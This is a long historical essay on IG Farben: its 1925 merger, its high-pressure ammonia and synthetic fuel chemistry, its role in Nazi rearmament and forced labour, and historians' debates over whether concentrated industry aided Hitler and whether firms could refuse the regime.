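# IG Farben: how Germany's chemical champion served Nazi rearmament, how the Allies broke it up, and what the case implies for frontier AI firms

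## How IG Farben was formed and what it could make

IG Farben (I.G. Farbenindustrie AG, or the IG for short) was a German chemical company formed in 1925 by the merger of BASF, Bayer, Hoechst, Agfa and two smaller firms. The Allies finished dividing it in 1952. It made dyes, medicines, fertiliser and photographic film, and under the Nazi government it became a main supplier of motor fuel and rubber made from coal. It used prisoners as forced labour to build a factory beside the Auschwitz concentration camp, and it part-owned the firm that sold Zyklon B, the pesticide the SS used to murder people in gas chambers. An American court at Nuremberg tried its managers in 1947 and 1948. Historians have argued ever since over how a private company came to serve a state in this way, and the question is newly relevant now that a handful of private companies build the most capable AI systems.

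### From rival dye makers to one company

In 1913 eight German firms made almost 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes and sold about four fifths of their output abroad. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst were large, while Agfa, Cassella, Kalle, Griesheim-Elektron and Weiler-ter Meer were smaller and more specialised. All eight competed for customers, and the cartels they formed (agreements between independent firms to fix prices, output or markets) rarely lasted more than a few years.

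Carl Duisberg, the chemist who ran Bayer, toured the United States in 1903, looked at Standard Oil and other big American trusts, and came home to propose that the German dye and drug makers merge. Hoechst declined and swapped shares with Cassella instead. So in 1904 Duisberg settled for an *Interessengemeinschaft* (IG), or "community of interests", with BASF and Agfa. The three companies stayed separate but pooled their profits and divided them in fixed proportions, with Bayer and BASF taking 43 percent each and Agfa 14. In 1916, during the First World War, Duisberg's group and Hoechst's joined in a single larger pool.

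Pooling profits removes most of a firm's reason to undercut its partners but does little to reduce duplication, and the members of the 1904 pool kept running separate factories and sales offices. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, traces this to German law, which let any member of a cartel leave without the others' consent. A firm that had closed its sales department or retired its name would be helpless if its partners left, so no firm would do either. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A merger solves it because no separate member remains to leave. Poege takes the argument from a 1953 book by Fritz ter Meer, a former IG director, so it is partly the company's account of itself, but it fits how the firms had behaved.

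Two more immediate pressures led to the merger. The German firms had lost their hold on export markets during the First World War, and Bayer's *I.G. Farbenindustrie AG (1925–1945)* dates the decision to merge to the mid-1920s, when it became clear that they would not regain their old position. Carl Bosch, the head of BASF, also needed a great deal of capital for his project to make gasoline from coal. BASF's *A Troubled Chapter in German Industrial History* calls him a key driving force behind the merger and lists financing the fuel project among his aims. The IG was therefore formed partly to fund synthetic fuel, years before the Nazis took power.

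The merger took effect on 2 December 1925. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst (which brought in Cassella and Kalle) each accounted for 27.4 percent of the share capital, Agfa for 9 percent, and Griesheim-Elektron and Weiler-ter Meer for the rest. Although BASF's share was the same as Bayer's and Hoechst's, its former business brought in 45 percent of total sales, thanks to fertiliser. Duisberg became chairman of the supervisory board, the body that oversees the managers of a German company. Bosch ran the company as chief executive until 1935.

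### Size and organisation

The new company had about 100,000 employees in 1926 and more than twice as many by 1938. Poege describes it as the largest company in Germany and the largest chemical company in the world, while BASF places it among the five most important chemical corporations. Its dominance in Germany is undisputed. Its inventors accounted for 5.8 percent of all patents by German inventors, and for up to 16.5 percent in chemistry. The American telephone monopoly AT&T, including its Bell laboratories, accounted for about 2 percent of patents by American inventors, according to Poege. Three of the IG's scientists won Nobel prizes.

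In 1931 the IG opened a headquarters in Frankfurt, then the largest modern office building in Europe, and moved its top management, sales organisation and accounts there. Production and research stayed where they were, an arrangement the managers called "centralized decentralization". Five works groups, each with its own strengths, ran 33 major production complexes. The Upper Rhine group (the old BASF plants at Ludwigshafen and Oppau, plus a big outlying works at Leuna in central Germany) specialised in high-pressure chemistry. The Lower Rhine group around Leverkusen, formerly Bayer, remained the centre for pharmaceuticals, which the IG still sold under the Bayer cross. The Berlin group made film, photographic paper and artificial silk.

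The specialisation was never complete. The IG kept at least 25 research laboratories across Germany, many works had their own patent offices, and most of the central factories still made a broad range of basic chemicals, intermediates and finished goods. A reorganisation in 1929 introduced product divisions that cut across the works groups, which reduced the autonomy of the old BASF sites. One of these divisions covered nitrogen, methanol, fuel and mining. But the groups survived as working units, each with its own plants, chemists and habits. The Allies later divided the company largely along the lines of these groups, because the main factories of the three big western groups happened to be in three different occupation zones.

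### One technique, several products

Much of the IG's political importance came from a single skill, running chemical reactions at high pressure and temperature over catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction without being used up). BASF had learned the skill by making ammonia.

Ammonia is a compound of nitrogen, which is free in the air, and hydrogen. The reaction is

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two of ammonia, which take up half the space, so raising the pressure pushes it towards ammonia, as Palmær (1931) explained in *Award ceremony speech* when Bosch received his Nobel prize. Heat speeds up the reaction but lowers the yield, and a good catalyst lets the plant run at a lower temperature. In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber showed BASF that the synthesis worked in the laboratory with osmium or uranium as the catalyst. BASF's management then gave Bosch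 the job of making it work on an industrial scale.

Bosch's Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), describes three problems: finding cheap gases, a durable catalyst, and a vessel that would not fail. BASF got its hydrogen from coal by making water gas, the mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide that forms when steam passes over hot coke. Osmium was impractical as a catalyst because the world's supply was only a few kilograms. Alwin Mittasch, a BASF chemist, tested about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 experiments (Stranges, 1984, *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*). He found that iron mixed with certain metal oxides was a cheap and effective catalyst.

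The reaction vessel was the hardest part to build. The first two steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch had started out as a metallurgist, and under a microscope he saw that hot compressed hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that gave it strength. He could find no affordable steel that would resist this, so he built the wall in two layers, with a thin lining of soft steel to contain the gas and a strong outer jacket to bear the pressure. The little hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through holes drilled in the jacket before it could do any harm. With this design, better compressors and new measuring equipment, BASF opened the first industrial ammonia plant at Oppau in September 1913.

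Ammonia is used to make fertiliser and nitric acid, which in turn is used to make explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, its natural source of nitrates for both, synthetic ammonia kept the army supplied. BASF added a second plant at Leuna to its works at Oppau in April 1917, and by the end of the war the two plants could make 620 tons of ammonia a day. Enemy aircraft treated Oppau as a military target, and Bosch remembered bombing "night after night". In the peace negotiations at Versailles, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, Bosch warned of famine if the French closed the plants, and he saved them by letting the French use the ammonia patent. The plants were dual-use, because the same equipment could supply farms or shell factories.

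The technique also worked for other products. Carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which make up water gas, combine under pressure to form methanol, a solvent and raw material. Until then, chemists had obtained methanol from wood. The first attempts to synthesize it produced a mixture of alcohols and other liquids. In 1923 BASF's chemists found they had to keep iron away from the reaction and use a catalyst of zinc and chromium oxides. Methanol soon became one of the industry's cheapest products. By 1932 Oppau was also making about 40,000 tons of urea a year from ammonia and carbon dioxide.

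Motor fuel was the next step and by far the most ambitious. Germany has plenty of coal and almost no oil. Both consist mainly of carbon and hydrogen, but coal has much less hydrogen, so adding hydrogen can in principle turn it into a liquid, a process called hydrogenation. In 1913 Friedrich Bergius, an independent chemist who later shared the Nobel prize with Bosch, patented a way to do this. He ground the coal, mixed it with oil to make a pumpable paste, and treated the paste with hydrogen at 100 to 200 atmospheres and 400 to 500°C. The oil spread the heat evenly and stopped the coal from turning to coke.

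Bergius, however, worked without catalysts and tried to liquefy coal and split the products into gasoline in one step. He got too little gasoline, and its quality was poor. BASF bought his patents, and in 1925 and 1926 its staff at Leuna fixed both defects with methods they knew from making ammonia. The first tank car of coal gasoline left Leuna in 1927.

The gasoline, too, could serve civilian or military customers. It went into private cars, and an air force could use the same process to free itself from imports. Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* argues that a country without oil in effect surrenders its sovereignty to foreign suppliers. That is a strong claim, but German planners who remembered the blockade had reason to think similarly.

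### Leuna gasoline and the price of oil

The fuel project was a bet that oil would become scarce and expensive, which looked sensible in 1927. That November, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Synthetic Petrol* (1927) reported that Leuna's costs would allow the new fuel to compete with natural oil in Germany and abroad. Then new discoveries increased the supply of oil, the Depression cut demand, and the price collapsed.

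Leuna's changes of raw material show the economic strain on making gasoline from coal. Britain's mines minister told Parliament that the plant began on brown coal, switched in 1929 to tars, which were more economical for a time, and returned to coal only in 1932 (Hansard, 1933). Its output is less certain. Palmær spoke of 250,000 tons of gasoline from brown coal in 1930, whereas Bosch gave 120,000 tons a year in May 1932. Output may have fallen in between, but Bosch's figure seems more reliable because he was running the company and Palmær's claim about the raw material is hard to reconcile with the minister's account. Bosch conceded that the slump and competition from oil had "held up development", but insisted that the process had a great future.

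In the transcript of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, a prosecutor tells Heinrich Bütefisch, a manager who had helped to run Leuna, that the IG lost more than 300 million marks on hydrogenation before December 1933, about half of its nominal capital. Bütefisch objected that these were "expenditures but not losses". He said the IG had taken in about 150 million marks for patents and know-how and had a working plant to show for the rest.

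The prosecutor wanted to show that the company had needed rescuing, and Bütefisch that it had not. But even by Bütefisch's figures, the net outlay was around 150 million marks, or a quarter of the nominal capital. His second point is also weaker than it looks, because if a plant can sell its gasoline only when the government keeps foreign oil expensive, its value depends on government policy.

The government was already helping the IG through the duty on imported oil, which it raised from 77.40 to 129 marks a ton in April 1930, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*. If the duty raised prices by its full amount, it was worth about 15 million marks a year to the IG on Bosch's output figure and 32 million on Palmær's. That was useful, but it would offset an outlay of this size only slowly, and any new government could remove the duty.

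By 1932 people were asking for that. The IG's own history of Leuna, an exhibit in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, describes repeated press campaigns against the fuel duties and quotes a Berlin daily complaining that drivers had to pay for "enormous wrong investments". The history was written in the Nazi years and presents the project as a fight against the "chains of Versailles", so it is poor evidence of what the managers were thinking in 1932. It is more reliable on the hostility they faced, because a company has little reason to invent criticism of itself.

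The IG could have closed the fuel plant and lived on dyes and medicines, which earned most of its profits. Bosch refused to give the plant up, and the company began to look for firmer state support. It was not a Nazi company at this point. Nazi propagandists attacked it as a tool of Jewish finance, and Bosch was close to a liberal party. *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* describes him as an opponent of the Nazis. BASF, a successor company, dismisses the idea that the IG helped Hitler to power as a myth, but acknowledges a small donation to the Nazi party in 1932 and exploratory talks about fuel late that year. BASF is not a neutral judge, but its admission about the talks runs against its interest. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the IG had fuel technology that a rearming state would want, but its plant could not cover its costs without state support.

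### Outline of events, 1933 to 1952

- December 1933: the IG and the government sign a contract guaranteeing the company a return on Leuna gasoline.
- 1935: Hermann Schmitz succeeds Bosch as chief executive.
- 1936: Hermann Göring takes charge of the Four Year Plan, a programme to make Germany ready for war within four years.
- 1938: the IG completes the removal of Jews from its board, and the state certifies it as a "German company".
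- September 1939: Germany invades Poland and the Second World War begins.
- 1941: the IG picks a site near Auschwitz for its fourth plant making Buna, its synthetic rubber.
- October 1942: the Buna/Monowitz concentration camp opens on the grounds of that plant.
- 1945: Germany surrenders, and the Allies confiscate the IG's property.
- July 1948: the Nuremberg court gives judgment on 23 of the company's managers.
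- December 1951 to January 1952: Hoechst, Bayer and BASF are incorporated again as separate companies.

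## The view that concentrated industry made the dictatorship stronger

The oldest explanation of how the IG came to serve the Nazi state is based on the company's size. On this view, a dictator can direct an economy more easily if a few giant companies and cartels already run it. The idea took shape in American politics before the war.

In April 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt warned Congress against letting private power grow "stronger than their democratic state itself", which he called the essence of fascism. His *Message to Congress on the Concentration of Economic Power* was mainly about the United States. He said that a tenth of one percent of American corporations owned 52 percent of all corporate assets, and that business was becoming "a concealed cartel system after the European model".

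In this picture private owners control the government. By September 1944 Roosevelt was describing something close to the reverse. In a letter quoted in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, by the legal scholar Daniel Crane (2023), he told his secretary of state that the Nazis had used the cartels as instruments of government. Showing that big business captured the state would require evidence that its leaders helped Hitler into office. Whom they supported in 1932 hardly matters to the view that Hitler captured big business, so long as their companies were there for him to use.

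Senator Harley Kilgore, whose subcommittee held hearings on German cartels in the winter of 1943–44, believed that business had captured the state. He later wrote that the cartels' "funds and influence made possible Nazi seizure of power". After the war, American antitrust lawyers and investigators went to Germany to break up the big companies. They could read records that the occupation forces had seized from German firms. They worked for the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS), which governed the American zone, until it effectively closed their branch in 1949.

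Their *Report on German Cartels and Combines*, which OMGUS released internally in March 1947, has three volumes. One is about cartels and the law. German courts enforced cartel agreements, and in 1897 the highest court accepted that firms might need them to avoid ruinous competition, an argument the US Supreme Court rejected the same year. The investigators used one historian's estimate that Germany had 4 cartels in 1865, 300 in 1900 and 2,100 in 1930. The volume ends with proposals to abolish interlocking directorships and to stop banks from owning and voting shares in industry. Another volume surveys the major industries and their part in rearmament, and the last describes how the largest combines became dominant. The investigators wrote that by 1928 companies such as the IG and the steel combine Vereinigte Stahlwerke were "in effect an industrial dictatorship", able to reorganise the German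 state if that suited them.

OMGUS had already produced a report on the IG alone in November 1945. *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018) reports that the OMGUS investigators said the company made all of Germany's synthetic rubber and lubricating oil, 88 percent of its magnesium, 75 percent of its nitrogen and 64 percent of its explosives. They concluded that the IG was a private business in name only.

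Some later writers treated the IG as a partner in rearmament, or even as one of its instigators. Joseph Borkin, who had written about German cartels as an American official during the war, gave his 1978 history of the company the subtitle *The Unholy Alliance Between Hitler and the Great Chemical Combine*. The East German historian Dietrich Eichholtz wrote in 1969 that the leading monopolies had shown "initiative" in the march towards war, which fitted the Marxist view of fascism as a servant of monopoly capital. This claim goes much further than calling the IG a convenient tool, and it depends on who proposed the company's fuel and rubber plants and who bore the risk. The IG did at least have a motive, since it was losing money on coal gasoline at Leuna and needed a government that would make the fuel profitable.

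### Five ways concentration could help a dictator

Crane defends a narrower version of the thesis. He accepts that most big companies did not want Hitler in power, and asks what Hitler could do with them once he was chancellor. Hitler was not yet a dictator when he took that office in January 1933. The Nazis held three of eleven cabinet posts and needed other parties' votes to pass the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. President Paul von Hindenburg remained commander-in-chief of the army until he died in August 1934. So for about a year and a half, Hitler needed help from institutions he did not control. Crane describes five ways concentrated industry helped to build and extend his power.

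A monopolist earns more than it could under competition, so it has money to give and a great deal to lose from a hostile government. The government can protect those profits or increase them through military orders and favours. If the company expects the government to last, each has something the other wants, even if they dislike each other, an arrangement Crane calls a Faustian bargain.

He tests the idea by imagining a German economy of small firms in 1933. No single firm would have had enough money or organisation to be worth courting. The government also could not easily have promised a few of them lasting monopoly profits, because it would have had to suppress their many competitors, who could then have become a serious opposition. A bargain with hundreds of firms is also hard to enforce, since each can take the benefits and leave the contributions to others. The argument is persuasive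 about bargaining but less so about power, because a government that cannot bargain with small firms may still be able to give them orders.

Large firms could carry out a policy across the country before the Nazi party fully controlled the civil service or the army. The IG had about 120,000 employees and owned several newspapers. On 1 May 1933 it lined up its plant workers to hear Nazi speeches. By August, the steel and arms maker Krupp was dismissing workers who refused to give the Nazi salute. An American War Department study found that the Nazis never built an economic administration independent of the big firms. They later gave Carl Krauch, an IG manager, a state office over the chemical industry. But much of this comes from having many employees, which a large firm in a competitive market would also have. Crane accepts this for some of these effects, but argues that only a dominant firm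 could bring a whole industry with it.

**Cartels as a means of control.** Two decrees of 15 July 1933 changed German cartel law. One gave the economics minister central control over cancelling cartel agreements. The other let him create compulsory cartels and force outsiders into existing ones. A decree of November 1936 made the cartels part of the state's administrative hierarchy, under official groups. These groups kept secret registers of each cartel's members and duties and reported any plans to regulate a market.

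A cartel already fixes prices and quotas for its members, tracks what each one makes, and watches for cheating, so a government that controls it does not need to build a bureaucracy to do these things. The size of the firms matters little, because many German cartels consisted of scores of small and medium-sized firms. This weakens the argument that small firms are harder to control, since a government could control them through their cartel. Crane admits that the Nazis might have organised the whole economy into cartels from scratch, but he claims that the existing ones made the job much faster.

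A **national champion** is a dominant private firm that a government favours because it serves national aims. At home, the IG could build the plants Germany needed for autarky, which meant replacing imports with domestic production to prepare for war. Abroad, it could hold back a foreign rival. In 1930 it set up a joint venture with Standard Oil of New Jersey that came to cover Buna rubber. Standard had to hand over any patents and know-how on Buna, but the IG did not have to do the same. As Germany rearmed, the IG delayed sharing its Buna technology, and Standard in turn stalled Goodyear and Dow when they asked for licences. When Japan cut off natural rubber from Southeast Asia, American chemists were years behind. All this helped Germany prepare for war but did much less to strengthen Hitler's hold on the country. Crane himself warns against treating a monopoly's help to the war effort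 as help to fascism.

**Less debate inside the firm.** In 1937 and 1938 the IG absorbed 46 subsidiaries, cut the number of board members, and moved most of its central committee's powers to its chief executive. It stopped circulating minutes widely and denied board members access to financial reports. Krupp went further in 1943, when a decree from Hitler put the whole firm under one family owner. Crane sees this as the dictatorship spreading into the company. It is the weakest of his mechanisms for explaining Hitler's rise, because Hitler had already held full power for about three years when the IG reorganised. It may do more to explain why so few people inside the company could object to what it did later.

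### Who paid the Nazis, and when

The most direct evidence of a bargain is the money industrialists gave the Nazis. On 20 February 1933, two weeks before a national election, Hitler and Göring met a group of leading industrialists in Berlin. Hitler promised to destroy the Marxists and rearm Germany, and the banker Hjalmar Schacht then raised three million marks for the Nazis' campaign. On 27 February the IG paid the party RM 400,000. In 2018 Crane called this by far the largest gift from any firm, but he leaves that claim out of his 2023 chapter.

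The IG's managers later said little about the payment. Georg von Schnitzler (1945), in *Affidavit concerning a meeting of industrialists with Hitler in February 1933*, swore that Bosch shrugged when von Schnitzler told him about the meeting. He said he did not know whether the company had paid, but guessed that its share was about 10 percent of the fund. Von Schnitzler sat on the IG's managing board and later stood trial at Nuremberg, so he had good reason to claim he knew little. His guess was close, since RM 400,000 is 13 percent of three million.

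The timing of the payment is more informative than its size. The IG paid four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, so it looks more like a company buying the goodwill of a new government than one that had put that government in office.

Henry Turner, a Yale historian, found the same pattern across German business. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, most of big business's political money went to the Nazis' conservative opponents. Most businessmen backed Hindenburg against Hitler in the 1932 presidential election. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen gave to the Nazis early, but few of his peers did. Turner found much more support for Hitler among small businessmen, who felt squeezed between the cartels and the trade unions. *Fascism and Capitalism* (Bauerkämper, 2022) notes that Turner's research also showed the party got more money from members' fees than from big industry's donations.

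This evidence contradicts Kilgore's claim that the cartels' money made the dictatorship possible. But Turner's finding does not clear the industrialists of blame. According to Bauerkämper, historians broadly agree that industrialists contributed significantly to the collapse of the republic, because many of them worked against it and wanted an authoritarian government instead.

Schönbach (2024) does not accept Turner's account. In *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, he adds up the gifts he can still document and finds that Ruhr heavy industry gave the Nazis at least 665,000 marks in 1932. He points out that this equals 34 percent of what the party's national leadership received from members' fees, but it is only 2 percent of the 34 million marks he estimates the party spent that year.

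Schönbach replies that donors hid most of what they gave, and he has some evidence of this for the IG. The company left its political donations out of its records, but a Nazi audit of December 1934 shows that it gave generously to the SA, the party's private army. He gives no dates for those gifts, so they may all have come after Hitler took office. The firmest evidence of IG donations before 1933 is still the small one in 1932 that BASF acknowledges.

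The American reports need care for a different reason. The historian Gerald Feldman warned that trustbusters wrote them "for prosecutorial purposes", and others have complained that the investigators knew little German economic history. Their claims can also be hard to judge. The 1947 report claimed that the coal magnate Emil Kirdorf had raised money for the Nazis through a levy on every ton of coal. Turner dismissed the levy as a myth, but Schönbach has since found a 1930 letter showing that the mine owners' association did collect 12 pfennigs a ton for a secret political fund. Nobody knows how much of that money reached the Nazis, and the report probably overstated the levy's importance.

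### Help that nobody intended

Crane replies that Turner asked what businessmen wanted, while he is asking what the structure of the economy made possible. A structure can help a dictator even if the people at the top of it voted for someone else. The cartels are the clearest case. Their members had set them up to keep prices high, and in July 1933 the economics minister took control of them.

Concentration may have helped Hitler in another unintended way, by making small businessmen resent the cartels and turn to the Nazis. Turner's own evidence is consistent with this. George Hallgarten, an earlier historian, argued that mass fascism grew out of monopoly prices and the pressure on small competitors.

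The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the Niskanen Center quotes, objects that Diarmuid Jeffreys's history of the IG, one of Crane's main sources, shows the company profiting from Nazi war aims but does not show concentration bringing such regimes to power. This objection weakens Kilgore's argument but applies only partly to Crane's, which is about how Hitler kept and extended power he already had.

Crane (2020), in *Fascism and Monopoly*, doubts that protecting democracy requires a big change in antitrust enforcement, because modern antitrust law would forbid most of the conduct that concentrated German industry before 1933. For the IG, this includes the profit pools of 1904 and 1916 and the merger of 1925. In many markets the merger produced a score of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which means that one firm had the whole market.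 But antitrust law is of little use once the state itself is building the monopoly.

Crane's claim that concentrated industry helped the dictatorship is harder to check than a claim about donations. He acknowledges that the Nazis may have created the monopolies, but the merger that formed the IG came more than seven years before Hitler took office. Comparisons between countries show that concentration is neither necessary nor sufficient for dictatorship. Franco took power in Spain, where small and medium-sized family firms dominated business, though he needed a civil war to do it. The United States remained a democracy even though General Motors, U.S. Steel and Standard Oil were all larger than the IG, and Washington largely suspended antitrust law in war industries during both world wars. These cases are compatible with Crane's claim, which is only that concentration helps dictatorship.

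A better test would compare German industries with one another. If Crane is right, the state should have brought the industries that were most concentrated or cartelised in 1932 under its direction sooner and more easily than the rest. The comparison would have to allow for the Nazis' special interest in chemicals, coal and steel, which were also highly concentrated.

Bauerkämper's cases do not fit the prediction well. Almost all the Ruhr's coal companies belonged to a single syndicate, but they resisted pressure to go into synthetic fuel, and only two hydrogenation plants resulted. The Ruhr's steelmakers refused to smelt low-grade German ore, so Göring founded a rival steel company named after himself. Farming was far more fragmented, yet in September 1933 the regime put it under one body, the Reichsnährstand, that could fix prices and regulate production and sales. Farmers are an imperfect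 comparison, because the Nazis also courted them with debt relief and higher prices. But the Ruhr cases suggest that concentration could give owners the strength to refuse the regime's demands, as well as something to sell to it.

The compulsory cartels offer a better test of Crane's argument, because some industries had no effective cartel before July 1933. If the economics ministry organised those industries as quickly as the others, and got the same obedience on prices and output, the old cartels had saved the Nazis little effort. Crane's case would be much stronger if the new cartels were slow to form and easy to evade.

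## The dispute over whether firms were free to refuse the Nazi state

When the Ruhr's steelmakers refused to smelt low-grade German ore, they lost their ore fields to Göring's new company but kept their steelworks. This could mean that the state punished refusal, or that firms usually lost little by refusing. The same question arises for the IG. If it could have refused without serious harm, its managers chose to serve the Nazi state. Otherwise, they were still making choices, but mostly among options the state had fixed.

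The dispute is over how much freedom the Nazi government left to managers who mainly wanted their firms to prosper. Very few studies still find enthusiasm for Nazi economics among German industrialists and bankers, as the historian Peter Hayes wrote in a foreword quoted in *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021).

### The case that firms could decline

Historians have often treated private ownership in Nazi industry as a formality. *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s* (Temin, 1991) compared Germany with the Soviet Union as part of a study of economies that combine private ownership with central planning.

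Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner (2006), economic historians at the University of Mannheim, rejected this view in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*. They accepted that the state rationed materials and licensed investment, but held that firms "still had ample scope to devise their own production and investment profiles". They argued that the regime generally respected freedom of contract, even for war-related projects, and let firms choose among several kinds of contract. It did so partly because Nazi officials believed that private owners had a stronger incentive to be efficient.

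If a ministry wanted a factory to replace an import, but managers expected the product to be unsaleable once trade recovered, the ministry could offer a subsidy or a guaranteed price to make the project worthwhile. If the terms were still not good enough, the firm could stay out. Buchheim and Scherner also wrote that the initiative for investment normally came from firms, not from a state planning agency. *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, which Buchheim edited in 2008, likewise found that firms kept "a high degree of autonomy".

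Nazi leaders threatened to take over private industry. Buchheim thought executives never took these threats seriously, because nationalisation would have harmed the regime more than it helped. Scherner added that the state rarely used force against firms once the Four Year Plan was under way.

### Guaranteed profits and constant threats

Hayes, who wrote *Industry and Ideology* (1987), a history of the IG under the Nazis, calls Buchheim and Scherner's main claims "half-truths" in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (2009). He agrees that the Nazis had no central plan and usually preferred inducements to force. But he argues that by 1938 the state was rationing every factor of production, and a manager who turned down a contract risked compulsion, stiff penalties for breaking the controls, and the loss of the business to a rival. In his account, guaranteed profits drew firms towards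 what the state wanted, and these risks deterred them from refusing. He allows that Buchheim and Scherner's account may fit smaller firms.

Part of the dispute is about wording. Hayes says his opponents claim that firms could accept or refuse the state's offers "without adverse consequences". In their own summary, Buchheim and Scherner make the weaker claim that the regime "generally" respected freedom of contract, which a few spectacular seizures would not refute.

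The threats are well documented. Hayes finds them throughout the period, with peaks in 1937–38 and 1940–41. In 1936 the carmaker Opel reported "a veiled threat of confiscation" to its American owner, General Motors. In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that if private enterprise did not carry out the Four Year Plan, the state would "assume full control of business". In October 1938 Brinkmann, a state secretary, told a conference of bankers and insurers not to underestimate the possibility of state management.

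A memorandum of 20 October 1938 is better evidence than speeches like Hitler's, which might have been bluster, because it records what threatened industrialists said to one another. Göring had told Wilhelm Zangen, the head of the official organisation of German industry, that exporters must earn another billion marks in the coming year. If they failed, he would appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole sectors of business. The memo's author, probably Ernst Poensgen, the chairman of the steel combine Vereinigte Stahlwerke, thought the state would expropriate firms if they gave it grounds to call their performance unsatisfactory. He wrote that business "never has been in such danger as today".

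The regime carried out a version of this threat in 1939, when it made Paul Walter commissar for coal, with authority to dictate output and distribution. This was milder than the expropriation Poensgen feared, but the mine owners disliked it enough that they did not want it repeated.

Hitler's own opinions make Buchheim's argument about costs less reassuring. Zitelmann (2022), in *The role of anti-capitalism in Hitler's world view*, finds that Hitler doubted whether nationalising everything was wise, because he thought it would stop the strongest firms from winning out. But from the mid-1930s he became increasingly convinced that a planned economy was superior. In February 1942, according to the free-market site Mises Wire, he told Goebbels that industrialists who would not submit to the government's directives "will have to lose their plants". He was talking to his own propaganda minister,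 so this was not simply a bluff to frighten businessmen.

### How the steelmakers lost the Salzgitter ore fields

The leading case of coercion began with a disagreement about cost. Germany was short of iron ore and of the foreign currency to buy it, but steelmakers were reluctant to use the ore at Salzgitter in northern Germany because it cost more to use than Swedish or Spanish ore. In February 1935 Wilhelm Keppler, one of Hitler's economic advisers, suggested to them that the state might use force.

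*Between Coercion and Cooperation* (Stallbaumer 1999) follows the conflict through Friedrich Flick's coal and steel group. In December 1936 Göring warned that an owner who could not decide to exploit his mines must sell them to someone who would. Further talks convinced Keppler and Paul Pleiger, the future head of the Hermann-Göring-Werke, that only a state company would exploit the mines. Göring announced the company in July 1937. Firms that had begun mining at Salzgitter had to hand over their ore to it in exchange for a minority of its shares.

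Poensgen and his colleague Albert Vögler drafted a memorandum against the plan. Göring followed their discussions through hidden microphones, telephone taps and an informer. Flick attended the steelmakers' meetings but thought the memorandum too combative. His associate was meanwhile negotiating with Pleiger over a transfer of property. On 13 August Göring thanked Flick for placing himself "in opposition to other leaders of the German iron and steel industry". A week later Flick sided with those leaders again, supporting a joint private company in place of Göring's.

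The final draft was ready a few days later. By then Göring had let the industrialists know that he was beginning to see their opposition as sabotage. According to Hayes, he indicated that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on executives who resisted. Flick and several others refused to sign, and the opposition collapsed.

How much this shows about ordinary dealings between firms and the state is debatable. The regime had put up with the steelmakers' reluctance for more than two years, and they received something for their ore. As Stallbaumer points out, nobody knows what would have happened if they had held out. But Göring had threatened the executives personally, so they had to consider the risk of prosecution in a dictatorship as well as whether losing an ore field would cost the company more than smelting bad ore.

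Hayes argues that one such example was enough. People in the Cold War still had reason to fear nuclear weapons, he says, even though none were used after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also thinks firms gave way more readily each time. In 1934 the government had to compel firms to fund Brabag, a synthetic fuel company. In 1937 the threat of legal charges was enough. In 1941 firms simply paid their share into Kontinentale Öl, a state-dominated company set up to exploit oil in conquered Eastern Europe. The last case is ambiguous, though, because Hayes himself says the firms wanted a share of the business there, so they may have paid out of greed rather than fear.

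Flick's cooperation in 1937 did not protect him for long. The Hermann-Göring-Werke wanted his Ruhr hard coal, and he hoped to get lignite mines in return from the Ignaz Petschek group, a Jewish-owned business the state was taking over. According to Stallbaumer, the state threatened to take Flick's mines without compensation as war approached. Flick threatened to break off the talks in November 1939 and appealed to Göring, who said he was busy. Flick eventually gave up a large part of his hard coal on terms that disappointed him.

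Yet for months the ministries had hesitated to simply seize the Petschek mines. They worried that an openly illegal seizure, even of Jewish property, would make the public think the state was hostile to capitalism, and that foreign and "aryan" investors might sue. So they investigated the family for alleged tax offences and used those as a pretext. Buchheim and Scherner are right that the regime cared about property rights, but in this case it cared mainly about appearing to respect them.

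### When the IG held back

Most large firms worried mainly about state-backed rivals, which the IG faced in the 1930s. When it was reluctant to expand synthetic fibre output as quickly as the regime wanted, five new regional firms, partly financed with public money, took on the production targets and competed with it.

The memory of losing ground to a state-owned rival affected a later decision about aluminium in Norway. Hayes quotes an October 1940 letter to the IG's chairman, which argued that the Hermann-Göring-Werke might step in if the IG did not. The letter said that the state had taken over the largest aluminium works after the First World War, leaving the IG with a fifth of production. Another state firm would shrink that share further and surely go into magnesium as well.

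The fibre case shows that the IG could refuse the state and survive. It faced competition as a result, which did real harm but was much less severe than confiscation. Buchheim and Scherner could fairly describe the worry about Norway as ordinary commercial reasoning, since any company fears a new entrant. But an ordinary entrant needs to expect a profit, while the state could fund one just to meet its production targets. The letter should also be read with some caution, because managers who wanted to expand in Norway had good reason to stress the danger of staying out.

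### Projects that firms wanted and could not build

Hayes has another objection, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Buchheim and Scherner study how firms responded to projects the government wanted, but Hayes asks what happened to projects the firms themselves wanted.

Hayes thinks German companies built up large reserves in the 1930s partly because they had little else to do with the money, so the reserves may not show that firms were free to invest. The government capped dividends, fixed the interest on capital held in reserve, and raised the tax on corporate profits by five percentage points a year, from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942. Officials also controlled access to the raw materials, machinery and workers that firms needed to build anything with what remained.

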